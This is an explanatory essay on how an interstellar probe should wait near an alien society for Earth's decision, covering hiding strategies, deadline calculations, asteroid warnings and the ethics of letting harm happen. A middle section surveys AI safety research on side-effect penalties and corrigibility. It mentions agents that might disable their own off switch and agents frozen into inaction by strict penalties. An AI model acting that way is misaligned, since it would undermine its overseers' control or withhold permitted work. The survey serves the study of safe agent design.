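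Once it has stopped, a small, cold probe in the outer part of a planetary system is very hard to find, but it also has a poor view and little sunlight. If it parks 100 times as far from a Sun-like star as Earth is from the Sun, it gets a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. From there, a one-metre telescope can't make out details smaller than about 10,000 kilometres on the inhabited planet, so an Earth-sized planet would be little more than a dot. The probe could still pick up strong radio signals, so it could learn more about a society that uses radio than about one that doesn't.

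A closer hiding place would solve some of these problems. Centauri Dreams' *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes James Benford's proposal to search for alien probes on the small asteroids that share Earth's orbit. These asteroids regularly come closer to Earth than anything except the Moon, and they offer a probe materials, constant sunlight, a firm anchor and concealment. A human probe could wait on a similar asteroid near an inhabited planet. But anyone who visited the asteroid could reach the probe, and the probe is not supposed to mine the asteroid's materials.

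### Lasting for the whole wait

Dust erosion should not be a serious problem for a parked probe. According to Centauri Dreams, Bracewell used laboratory measurements of meteorites, which lose between 0.2 and 10 millimetres of their surface every million years. At those rates, a probe would lose at most 0.02 millimetres over a 2,000-year wait, so a thin coating would be enough to protect it.

Electronics and power are more likely to fail. NASA and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology have built prototype electronics that can repair their own radiation damage 1,000 to 10,000 times. If a probe needed one such repair a month, its electronics would last 83 to 833 years, while a signal's round trip from 100 light-years away takes 200 years. A nuclear power source like Voyager's runs on plutonium-238, whose heat output halves every 88 years, so about a fifth would remain after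 200 years.

Hibernation saves power and reduces wear. No answer can arrive before 2*d*/*c* has passed, so the probe can keep its main receiver off until then, but it still has to watch for changes at the target. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' April 2026 survey of probe ideas suggests that an alien probe might wake only briefly, once every several thousand years. Such a probe could miss a society's entire development from farming to spaceflight. Near an industrial society, where the right decision might change within 15 years, it would have to wake at least every year or so. Earth would also have to keep repeating its answer for longer than the probe's longest sleep.

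Sending spare probes would avoid relying on one machine. Suppose probes fail at random after 200 years on average. One probe then has a 37% chance of lasting through a 200-year wait. The chance that at least one lasts is 75% with three probes and 99% with ten. These last two figures assume the probes fail independently, so a shared design flaw would make the real chances lower.

### Landing, mining and copying

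A probe could also maintain itself with local material. Mining a tonne of metal from a kilometre-wide asteroid would remove only about a billionth of it. The probe could not undo this, but the loss would be trivial unless the asteroid had some special value to the inhabitants. The larger risks are that somebody sees the work or later finds its traces, and that a small repair programme grows into an industry.

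Replication would produce such an industry. A probe needs local material to build copies, so a ban on mining would also prevent copying. Copies that had already left would be hard to recall. A radio order could overtake a copy travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, but the copy could turn back only if it carried enough fuel. Several readers of the Centauri Dreams survey also worry that copying errors could gradually change what the probes do.

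Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who has chaired working groups on SETI, takes a stricter view in a 2013 essay for Centauri Dreams. He warns designers never to give intelligent probes the ability to reproduce. He also suggests extending today's planetary-protection rules so that a probe would not land on a planet that might have life, or even enter its atmosphere.

A ban on landing also limits which orbits a probe can use. If a probe fails in a low orbit around a planet with an atmosphere, drag will eventually pull it down, and any parts that survive will reach the surface. Only a high, stable orbit keeps the probe off the planet after it stops working. The ban also leaves Earth with less evidence, since some questions about microbes may be impossible to answer from orbit.

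### Keeping a way out

The ability to leave adds a lot of mass because a rocket has to carry its departure fuel while it brakes. The rocket equation gives the mass before a manoeuvre as *e*<sup>Δ*v*/*v*<sub>e</sub></sup> times the mass after it, where Δ*v* is the change in speed and *v*<sub>e</sub> is the speed of the exhaust. Suppose a probe that only needs to stop has to start braking with ten times its empty mass. If it must also be able to leave at its original speed, it needs to start with 100 times its empty mass. Leaving at a tenth of that speed takes only 12.6 times. A slow exit therefore needs much less fuel, but it offers less protection against anyone who gives chase.

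Storing fuel can also be a problem. Liquid hydrogen, for example, boils away unless it is kept extremely cold. A probe could make fresh fuel from local ice, but then it would have to mine to be able to leave.

Leaving would be a poor way to wait for Earth's decision. The probe could no longer watch the target, and it would probably lack the fuel to return. Earth's answer would also have to catch up with the probe, and might miss it if the probe had not reported its new course. Michaud recalls an earlier proposal by Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov, in which visitors study a world for a long time and then either make contact or leave without a trace. Because leaving is one of those two choices, a probe that left early would be making the decision it had referred to Earth. Moving farther from the target would often be better, because the probe would be harder to find but could still watch.

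### Watson's plan for a hidden probe

Few people have described in detail how a probe should wait near an alien society. The fullest attempt is probably *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann – Bracewell Probe*, a thought experiment that Steve Watson posted in two parts on his personal blog, stevewatson.info, in June 2026. It leaves most of the engineering open. His probe copies itself, like von Neumann's machines, and eventually tries to talk to the inhabitants, like Bracewell's messenger. It must not endanger humanity, harm the inhabitants or endanger itself.

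Watson sorts target systems into six cases, depending on what its makers can observe before the probe leaves.

| Case | Signs seen from a distance | How the probe begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No life | Smaller probes in low orbit and on the surface |
| 2 | Life but no technology | Low orbit, and the surface if it can stay hidden and secure there |
| 3 | Some technology, but no dense energy sources | Low orbit |
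| 4 | Industry with dense energy sources, but no interplanetary activity | Trial asteroid passes, then probes disguised as asteroids |
| 5 | Limited interplanetary activity | A message asking permission to visit |
| 6 | Activity throughout the system | A message asking permission to visit |

Watson would also have the probe's makers ask permission if a society is already in Case 4 before launch. The asteroid passes are presumably for a society that industrialises while the probe is in flight.

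After arrival, the probe keeps track of what the inhabitants could detect and withdraws outward as their technology improves.

| Detection level | What the inhabitants could detect | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because nobody is there | Works on the surface and in low orbit |
| 1 | Only what they can detect without technology | Keeps surface work isolated from them |
| 2 | Activity on the planet | Ends surface work |
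| 3 | Activity in orbit or nearby | Moves its facilities to other planets, moons or asteroids, and watches from probes hidden in passing asteroids |
| 4 | Activity in the inner system | Moves all its facilities to the outer system and disguises where the asteroids come from |

This withdrawal is the most useful part of the plan. It lets the probe gather close-up evidence while that is fairly safe, then accept less detailed observations to stay hidden. The plan works best if the inhabitants' ability to detect the probe improves slowly, and Watson assumes that this ability rises one level at a time. The probe would have to start moving before they reached the next level, because moving a large facility is easy to notice. It would also have to remove every trace from the surface that later archaeologists could find.

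Watson thinks a Case 4 society could almost certainly observe the probe braking, depending on the type of engine, but would probably not recognise it as a probe. He also considers it highly implausible that a society that looked no more advanced than Earth before the 18th century would have spacecraft by the time the probe arrived. The probe therefore doesn't need to be able to leave immediately.

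That is reasonable for the journeys he has in mind, about five light-years at a tenth of the speed of light. Counting the flight and the light delay, the last observations before launch would be only about 55 years old when the probe arrived. But at that speed, their age on arrival grows by 11 years for every light-year travelled. For a target 24 light-years away, they would be about 260 years old. Earth went from the technology of 1700 to the first interplanetary spacecraft in about that time.

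While it waits, the probe would do some things that commit Earth before anyone there has made a decision. It mines the outer system and builds what Watson calls extensive infrastructure, which it could not fully undo. It also launches copies of itself toward other stars, and he accepts that a Case 4 society could probably detect the launches.

The asteroid passes are the riskiest step. Watson would send several asteroids close to the inhabited planet to see how near they could come before the inhabitants reacted. He thinks an interception is highly unlikely and would be harmless. But the test works only if the inhabitants notice the asteroids, and those without spaceflight might be terrified to see several coming toward them. That seems to break his rule against appearing to be an imminent threat. A course error could also cause an impact, which nobody could undo.

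A probe waiting for Earth's answer could withdraw outward, as in Watson's plan, but skip the mining, copying and asteroid passes. It would then have to bring an escape system, because Watson's probe builds its means of departure from local material. Watson's plan also has no step for asking Earth. The probe reports to the probe that built it, partly to avoid revealing where Earth is, and decides for itself when to make contact.

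The second part, on visits to known technological societies, does require an escape system before launch. The probe stops far outside the society's planetary system, away from the plane of the planets' orbits, and leaves at once if the inhabitants say it is unwelcome. Before launching it, its makers ask the inhabitants for permission and give them a deadline. The makers launch the probe if they receive no reply by then, but not if the inhabitants refuse or send contradictory replies. Watson thinks a society at this level would very likely notice the message and be able to answer. But silence could also mean that the inhabitants had failed to agree. The makers would then launch the probe, though they would not have done so if the inhabitants had sent their conflicting answers.

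### What counts as doing nothing?

Several of these holding actions assume that a probe does less harm when it does less. AI safety researchers have studied a related question while trying to stop artificial agents from causing *side effects*, which are unnecessary changes to their surroundings. An agent trained to fetch a box as quickly as possible might knock over a vase, because nobody told it that the vase mattered. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

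total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is a *baseline* state for comparison, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

An early paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), compared three baselines in small simulated grid worlds. The table shows how each baseline can go wrong and a possible equivalent for a probe.

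| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong | What a probe might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it | Stop the inhabitants from changing their own world |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break | Deflect an asteroid on Earth's orders, then put it back on course |
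| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It opens a door, then leaves it open so that the wind breaks a vase | Nudge an asteroid and fail to correct its path |

Krakovna and colleagues also needed a way to measure *d*. Their *relative reachability* measures how many possible future states the agent has made harder to reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

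The sum covers all *N* possible states *x*, and *R*(*s*; *x*) ranges from 0, if the agent cannot get from *s* to *x*, to 1, if it can do so easily. Suppose a probe could bring about any of ten situations if it waited, but landing would rule out three of them. Landing would then have a penalty of 0.3, while taking pictures would have no penalty because it would rule out none.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their *attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. It penalises gains as well as losses, because an agent that disabled its own off switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal. Five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their grid worlds. Turner and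 colleagues explain that an agent that does not know the right goal can often preserve its ability to pursue it by preserving its ability to pursue many others. A waiting probe similarly does not know what Earth will tell it to do.

Doing nothing carries no penalty in this system, but it can still cause harm when something is already in motion. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent does nothing. Comparing its actions with doing nothing therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021) add that comparing with inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human while the car was already moving. They describe finding a safe baseline for such tasks as an open problem.

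A probe faces the same difficulty whenever it has started something that will continue without it. It therefore has to finish or reverse that process before it starts waiting, then keep doing the routine work that holds its orbit steady.

The stepwise baseline has a particular weakness here. In the 2020 LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (Vika) describes a car that speeds up and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent incurs the penalty when it accelerates. Hitting the pedestrian then becomes the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

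### How later research changed the baseline

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, which gives the agent a reason to correct its earlier actions. They rewarded the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. They noted that this baseline is what happens by default, which may not be safe. A disaster that would have happened without the agent does not count as its side effect, so a probe using this method could watch a preventable disaster without penalty. We therefore can't judge from a low side-effect score alone whether waiting is right.

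In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested whether the attainable utility penalty would be practical in a more complicated world, a game with billions of possible states. With default settings, their agent earned 98% of the reward of one trained without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. A probe with too strict a rule might likewise fail to make repairs or report home.

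More recent proposals treat waiting as an action that designers have to specify. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI assistant a strict order of priorities. Waiting for a human's reply comes first, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding unnecessary impact and doing its task. The assistant cannot choose to leave the world unchanged, which serves only as a point of comparison. This ranking suits a probe that refers a decision to Earth, since the probe would wait for the reply even when it could complete its task with little impact. But in the single-round version, the human replies within the same round, so the situation has no time to change while the assistant waits.

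*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the "safe default" for an AI agent's intended action as the available action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. A contract fixes the default beforehand, so the operator cannot pick a convenient one later. For a probe that intended to land and take samples, the default might be to study the planet's air from orbit. Designers would have to choose these defaults before launch for every kind of encounter they could foresee.

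According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a tool called POLAR blocks an AI agent from taking actions that are hard to reverse. A probe could similarly be blocked from landing, mining or copying itself until a valid message from Earth lifts the block.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline in which nobody deploys the agent. The agent has done harm if the outcome is worse than that baseline, even if the harm is as small as a broken vase. For a probe, the baseline would be a planet that no probe had visited. This comparison includes damage from the arrival itself, which a comparison starting when the probe begins to wait would miss.

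### How the wait should end

The probe should act on an answer from Earth only if the facts behind it still hold. If Earth tells the probe to land because the planet seemed to have only microbes, but the probe has found animals since it sent its question, it should stay in orbit and report them, even though this means waiting again.

The probe also needs a time limit in case no answer comes. Like a command-loss timer, the limit has to be longer than the whole wait, which includes the signal's round trip and Earth's deliberation. For a probe at Proxima Centauri, allowing 20 years for deliberation would make the limit about 29 years. The probe can repeat its question every year without lengthening the wait, and Earth can repeat its answer, so one lost message need not add another round trip.

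What the probe may do when the limit runs out matters more than the limit's exact length. If silence counted as permission, the probe would take its most serious step just when communication had failed. Watson's rule for asking the inhabitants' permission has this weakness. A safer rule would let the probe stop relying on Earth's answer but keep the bans on landing, mining and copying until some other authorised procedure lifted them.

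Some events should end the wait early. In *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker*, Watson names three that would make it pointless to keep avoiding contact: the inhabitants launch their own interstellar probes, they search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or they detect the probe. The second would have left a hidden probe in our solar system with no reason to avoid contact after 1960, when Drake first listened for alien signals. But a few astronomers cannot consent to contact on behalf of everyone else. A probe would also struggle to detect a search that only listens, unless the searchers talked about it on the radio.

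Being detected is a stronger reason for the probe to change its behavior, but it would need clear signs of detection, such as a radar beam that kept returning to it, a spacecraft heading toward it, or a message aimed straight at it. Once the inhabitants have found the probe, hiding no longer achieves much, but the probe can still avoid landing, mining or revealing where Earth is. It could also move farther away if the inhabitants seemed alarmed.

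The probe's decline should be another trigger. In 2017, NASA steered Cassini into Saturn while it still had enough fuel, because a dead spacecraft might later have hit a moon that could support life. A waiting probe should likewise move to a stable orbit far from the inhabited planet while it can still steer, and it should reserve enough fuel for that move.

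## When does waiting rule out the choices it was meant to protect?

A probe that stays silent in a safe orbit and saves its fuel can still lose choices because of events around it. The case for waiting depends on *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Waiting loses that benefit if the choice is no longer available when Earth's answer reaches the probe.

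| What happens | Choices that expire | Could the probe foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster strikes the inhabitants | Preventing it, or warning them | Often for an asteroid, seldom for an epidemic |
| They discover the probe | Staying hidden, and letting Earth decide how contact begins | Partly, by watching their technology |
| They become able to resist or retaliate | Acting against their wishes, or leaving safely | The trend, but probably not the date |
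| Another expanding party arrives | Meeting the inhabitants first, or protecting them from the newcomers | Only if it sees the newcomers coming |
| The probe fails | All of them | Slow decline, but not a sudden fault |

A fly-by probe also loses every choice when its single pass ends.

### The deadline rule

Suppose a probe foresees that an asteroid will hit an inhabited planet after a *warning time*, *w*. It immediately asks Earth what to do. The answer arrives after the round-trip delay plus Earth's deliberation time, and the probe then needs a further time *a* to act on it. Referral works only if all of this fits within the warning time:

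2*d*/*c* + *D* + *a* ≤ *w*

The greatest distance from which the probe can usefully ask is therefore

*d* = *c*(*w* − *D* − *a*) / 2.

If a probe has 100 years' warning and needs 20 to act, and Earth needs ten to decide, 70 years remain for the question and the reply to travel. The probe must therefore be within 35 light-years of Earth. At exactly that distance, Earth receives the question in year 35 and replies in year 45, and the reply reaches the probe in year 80, when it must start work. At 36 light-years, the reply would arrive two years too late.

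The probe needs so long to act because a small push takes years to move an asteroid far enough. In a rough straight-line estimate, changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second would shift it by about the Earth's radius over 20 years. With only two years left, the same shift would need a change in speed ten times as large.

| Case | Warning (years) | Earth decides (years) | Probe acts (years) | Farthest distance (light-years) |
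|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Quick decision | 100 | 1 | 20 | 39.5 |
| Slow decision | 100 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Probe prepares while waiting | 100 | 10 | 5 | 42.5 |
| Half the warning | 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten times the warning | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 485 |
| Eight years' warning, everything else instant | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each extra year of warning adds half a light-year to the range, and each extra year of deliberation or action removes the same amount. While it waits, the probe can shorten *a* by moving an impactor (a heavy object to crash into the asteroid) into position. If its holding rules banned mining, it would have to bring the impactor from home.

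The last row is the most restrictive, because even with an instant decision and an instant rescue, a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would need about eight and a half years' warning. If a disaster gives only a few years' warning, no probe at another star can get a decision from Earth in time.

Most estimates put the nearest society much farther away than Proxima. At 1,000 light-years, the warning would have to exceed 2,000 years. Asteroid forecasts seldom reach that far, because each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in the predicted orbit. One of the longest forecasts is for the asteroid 1950 DA, which has a small chance of hitting Earth in 2880. With that much warning, and the same 30 years for decision and action, a probe could be up to about 410 light-years away and still refer the decision to Earth.

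### How much warning do real asteroids give?

In late 2004, astronomers calculated that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth 25 years later, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). If a probe at Proxima had the same warning, message travel time would leave about 16 years for Earth to decide and the probe to carry out a rescue.

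Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, in the last days of 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1%. The discovery gave just under eight years' warning, about six months less than a message and its reply would take to travel between Proxima and Earth.

Apophis and 2024 YR4 were both false alarms. Astronomers cleared Apophis within days, after they found it in images taken three months before its discovery. In 2025 they ruled out an Earth impact by 2024 YR4, but not a lunar one. Ground-based telescopes could not have seen it again until 2028, which would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). Astronomers found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) estimates that it will pass 22,900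 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows for reaching the asteroid, including some for an impactor like NASA's DART, which changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos. But a mission launched at the first alarm would have tried to deflect an asteroid that was going to miss Earth anyway.

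A probe should therefore ask Earth at the first alarm and keep measuring while it waits. If the asteroid was going to miss anyway, the question only leads to some needless deliberation on Earth, but a push could turn the miss into a hit. The probe can wait until *w* − *a*, the last moment when a rescue would still work. If Earth's answer can't arrive by then, waiting for it means letting the asteroid hit.

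### Being found, resisted or overtaken

The deadline rule also applies to the other ways a choice can expire, although their warning times are harder to estimate. The rule needs a forecast of a particular event, whereas the ratio of the wait to the pace of change gives the odds that a situation will drift.

Steve Watson's plan for a hidden probe, published on stevewatson.info, separates detection, when the inhabitants notice something odd, from discovery, when they recognise it as a possible probe. A probe might use the time between the two to move away. Watson accepts that no probe could hide from arbitrarily advanced aliens.

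Earth's history suggests that the warning could be short. Only 15 years separated the first satellite, in 1957, from the first spacecraft to enter the asteroid belt, in 1972. Suppose a civilization around another star followed the same timeline, and a probe hidden in its asteroid belt treated its first satellite as the warning. If Earth took two years to decide and the probe took one to move, 12 years would remain for signals to travel both ways, so referral would work only within six light-years.

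The inhabitants might also find the probe and say nothing. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that aliens who picked up Earth's radio leakage could spend years preparing for contact before we knew they had detected us. Similarly, Earth might still be debating whether to keep a probe hidden long after the inhabitants had found it.

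A society could become able to attack a probe soon after reaching space. In 1959, two years after the first satellite, the US Air Force fired a test missile to within about six kilometres of an orbiting spacecraft. A probe near such a society could lose the chance to leave safely before Earth's answer arrived, even if the probe were at the nearest star.

A probe that waits would also lose the ability to act against the inhabitants' wishes once they caught up with it technologically. Baum and colleagues expect contact to follow the wishes of the stronger side, which they think would probably be the aliens. Near a less advanced society, the probe would be the stronger side at first. Losing that advantage is a poor reason to hurry, because the inhabitants would gain the power to refuse. If the probe's makers treated the loss as a deadline, they would have a reason to use force while they still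 could.

If another civilisation is expanding towards the system, the probe might see its launch. Suppose the newcomers set out from a distance *x* at speed *v*. Light from the launch arrives after *x*/*c* and the newcomers after *x*/*v*, so the warning time is

*w* = *x*/*v* − *x*/*c*.

If newcomers travelled at half the speed of light from 100 light-years away, the probe would have 100 years' warning, the same as for the asteroid in the worked example. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light, it would have only ten years' warning, even if they came from 1,000 light-years away. These are upper limits, because the probe might not notice the launch or recognise what it was.

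The newcomers could come from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) calculates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. These are only possible starting points, and nobody has found evidence of any such expansion. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model by the astronomer David Kipping. Its main inputs are how often civilisations that send self-replicating probes appear, how fast the probes spread, and when in cosmic history the first ones set out. Nobody has measured any of these, so a waiting probe could not calculate its chance of meeting newcomers.

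The probe's own decline is easier to forecast. If its power will run out in 100 years, it has 100 years of warning, and it can use Earth's answer only if the answer arrives while there is still time to act.

### Is letting a disaster happen as bad as causing one?

If the probe in the worked example were 60 light-years from Earth, Earth's answer would arrive in year 130, 30 years after the impact. The inhabitants are farmers without telescopes, and only the probe can save them, so they would die if it waited for permission.

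One defence of waiting is that allowing harm is less serious than doing it. Woollard illustrates this with two cases in *The New Trolley Problem*. Bob has a snakebite that will kill him unless he reaches a hospital. In the first case, a boulder blocks his road, and he can get past only by pushing it onto a man called Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder but may drive on, although in both cases Victor dies if Bob gets to the hospital and Bob dies if he doesn't.

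Woollard explains the difference through ownership. Our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others may not interfere with them against our wishes and we do not always have to use them for others' needs. That argument clearly counts against a probe that takes over an inhabited planet. It gives much less support to a probe that watches an impact it could prevent. Bob would have to give up his life to save Victor, while the probe might give up only some fuel and a little secrecy.

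The philosopher James Rachels doubted that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's. Frances Kamm replied that if killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan argued that even if these two cases are equally bad, killing and letting die may not be equally bad in every case. Jones also wants his cousin dead, while a waiting probe may not want to harm anyone.

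Defenders of waiting might add that the asteroid would have hit even if nobody had sent the probe, but Jonathan Bennett thought this kind of reasoning was a muddle. Someone who could have prevented the deaths and chose not to had something to do with them, unlike someone who was never there. Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction between killing and letting die, accepted that an unjustified failure to save someone can be as bad as an unjustified killing. On his view, the probe still needs a justification for letting the inhabitants die, though less of one than for killing them.

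If the probe tries to deflect the asteroid and fails, it could cause harm rather than just allow it. Too weak a push would only move the impact elsewhere on the planet, perhaps onto people who would otherwise have survived. The choice resembles the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Kamm argues that nobody should divert it from five people towards five others. By the same reasoning, the probe should not push unless it expects the asteroid to miss the planet or do much less damage.

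The probe could begin preparing a rescue without committing to finish it. Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing help counts as allowing harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the help either has not yet started to work or needs continuing effort from them. On that account, if the probe moved an impactor into position and then turned it away on Earth's orders, it would be allowing the asteroid to hit. But if it had already deflected the asteroid and then pushed it back, it would be killing the inhabitants.

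The probe would have a stronger duty to act if it had caused the danger, for example if one of Watson's trial asteroid passes had gone wrong and left a rock on course to hit the planet. Nathan Hanna thinks that someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the victim should do so, even instead of saving five other people from drowning. Likewise, the probe would have more reason to correct its mistake than to prevent an equally serious natural disaster.

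A rescue might also cause harm centuries later, perhaps through wars between people who would never have been born without it. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, risks like this would mean we should do as little as possible in everyday life too. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the action raises someone's risk at the time. On her view, unforeseeable later harms would not rule out a rescue that made everyone on the planet safer.

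It is also unclear whether the probe or its designers would be responsible. Woollard argues that designing a machine to allow harm may not have the same moral weight as allowing harm oneself. Whether it does depends partly on how we understand the machine's behaviour and on conventions not yet settled. Kamm suggests that reasons based on a victim's moral status apply to machines as well as people, while reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Such a machine could not refuse to help because it had a life of its own to lead. Watson's probes might be different, because he describes each as an intelligent being with value in itself and interests of its own. But the designers choose before launch whether a probe must wait for permission, and if they know the answer will come too late, they are also choosing what happens to the inhabitants.

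### Watson's case against standing by

Watson's plan bans a probe from harming aliens but does not require it to save them from anything else, so a probe that followed the plan literally could let the asteroid hit. In *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker*, his second essay on stevewatson.info (17 June 2026), Watson asks whether a policy of staying hidden can be justified when the inhabitants face a harm the probe could prevent.

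Because aliens may not share human ethics, Watson puts the argument in terms of preferences. If X can prevent harm to Y only by giving up Z, and X lets the harm happen, then X prefers Z to preventing the harm. Survivors who later found the probe would reason this way about its makers. He expects them to see the probe as culpable, and perhaps as effectively hostile, unless they could understand why its makers valued Z so highly.

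Watson considers three things Z might be. The makers might want to see what cultures can become without outside influence, or to study their development without disturbing it. They might also want what he calls hygiene, letting a culture fail if it can't overcome its own problems, because its faults might otherwise destroy it later or cause trouble for its neighbours. He leaves open whether any of these justifies staying hidden after the inhabitants could understand what the probe was.

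In a referral, Z is Earth's control over the decision, which Watson does not discuss. If an answer from Earth could have arrived in time, survivors might accept that a machine should not make such a choice alone. They would be less likely to accept this if the machine's makers had known that no answer could arrive in time.

The makers could reply that a rule covers many encounters, and that probes free to intervene might do more harm overall than probes that wait. Their rule would then reflect distrust of the probe's judgement, not indifference to the inhabitants. This reply is serious because a probe could misread an alien society, but it is weaker when the danger is an asteroid, whose path the probe can measure without understanding anyone's culture.

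### Would a rescue expose the probe or make the aliens dependent?

The probe could often save farmers from an asteroid without showing itself. If it pushed the asteroid decades before impact, far from the planet, people without telescopes would probably notice nothing. Inhabitants with telescopes might see the asteroid change course and wonder why. The risk of exposure depends on the inhabitants' technology, and Earth would have to weigh that risk against their lives.

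If the inhabitants could deflect the asteroid themselves, the probe could just warn them. The warning would reveal that somebody was watching but leave the decision to the inhabitants. Watson thinks such contact is fairly safe, because the historical harms he considers came from conquest, competition for resources and force. His examples of more peaceful influence include the spread of Greek learning to the Islamic world. He admits that cases of contact through communication alone are hard to find, and that Chinese scholars who opposed Buddhism thought its ideas were harming their society.

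Dependence is a stronger objection to repeated help than to a single rescue. If the probe secretly stops every asteroid, the inhabitants cannot knowingly rely on it, but they may see no reason to build their own defences, and they will be unprotected when it fails. The probe could reduce this problem by explaining the danger once contact is acceptable.

The hygiene argument is weak for an asteroid impact, because having no telescopes is not a flaw that a culture passes on to its neighbours. It is stronger when a society is destroying itself through war or pollution. But stopping a war might require the probe to take sides or use force, so the risk of doing harm would also be much greater.

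If an asteroid is about to kill everyone on a planet, waiting is irreversible, while a discreet deflection keeps the inhabitants alive and lets Earth decide later whether to make contact. Defenders of waiting often say that intervention is harder to undo, which is true of giving away a technology, because the inhabitants can't forget how it works. The case for waiting is weakest when the disaster is natural, the forecast is reliable, and the rescue is discreet and needs few resources.

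Watson's tests for harm also make an asteroid strike an easier case than most. Under them, intervening harms a society if its people would rather have been left alone, and holding back harms it if they would rather have been helped. A probe can't ask them without beginning contact, but it can reasonably assume that most would want to survive an asteroid. It would have to be much less confident about which side they would want to win a war.

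### What waiting costs the sender

Delay also hurts a sender that wants to spread widely, because the expansion of the universe steadily moves distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of our reach at 16.5 billion light-years, close to Olson's figure, and calculates that it shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Of the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within reach, about three become unreachable each year.

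| Delay before setting out | Share of those galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 in the Local Group |

These percentages are similar for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord argues in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people achieved in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

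Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer galaxies within reach because they include only bright ones and assume that probes coast, gradually slowing as space expands. Applying Ord's yearly proportion to their counts gives a rough estimate of how many galaxies a year's delay would put out of reach at each probe speed.

| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Time for one to slip away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 43 years |
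| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 6.6 years |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 1.2 years |

Increasing probe speed from 50% to 80% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, while waiting a million years reduces that number by only about 0.02%. A sender that used the time to develop faster probes could therefore gain far more galaxies than it lost.

These figures depend on the universe continuing to expand at an accelerating rate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, the same value Ord uses. Redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord cautions that the limits may not apply if a different cosmological model replaces the present one.

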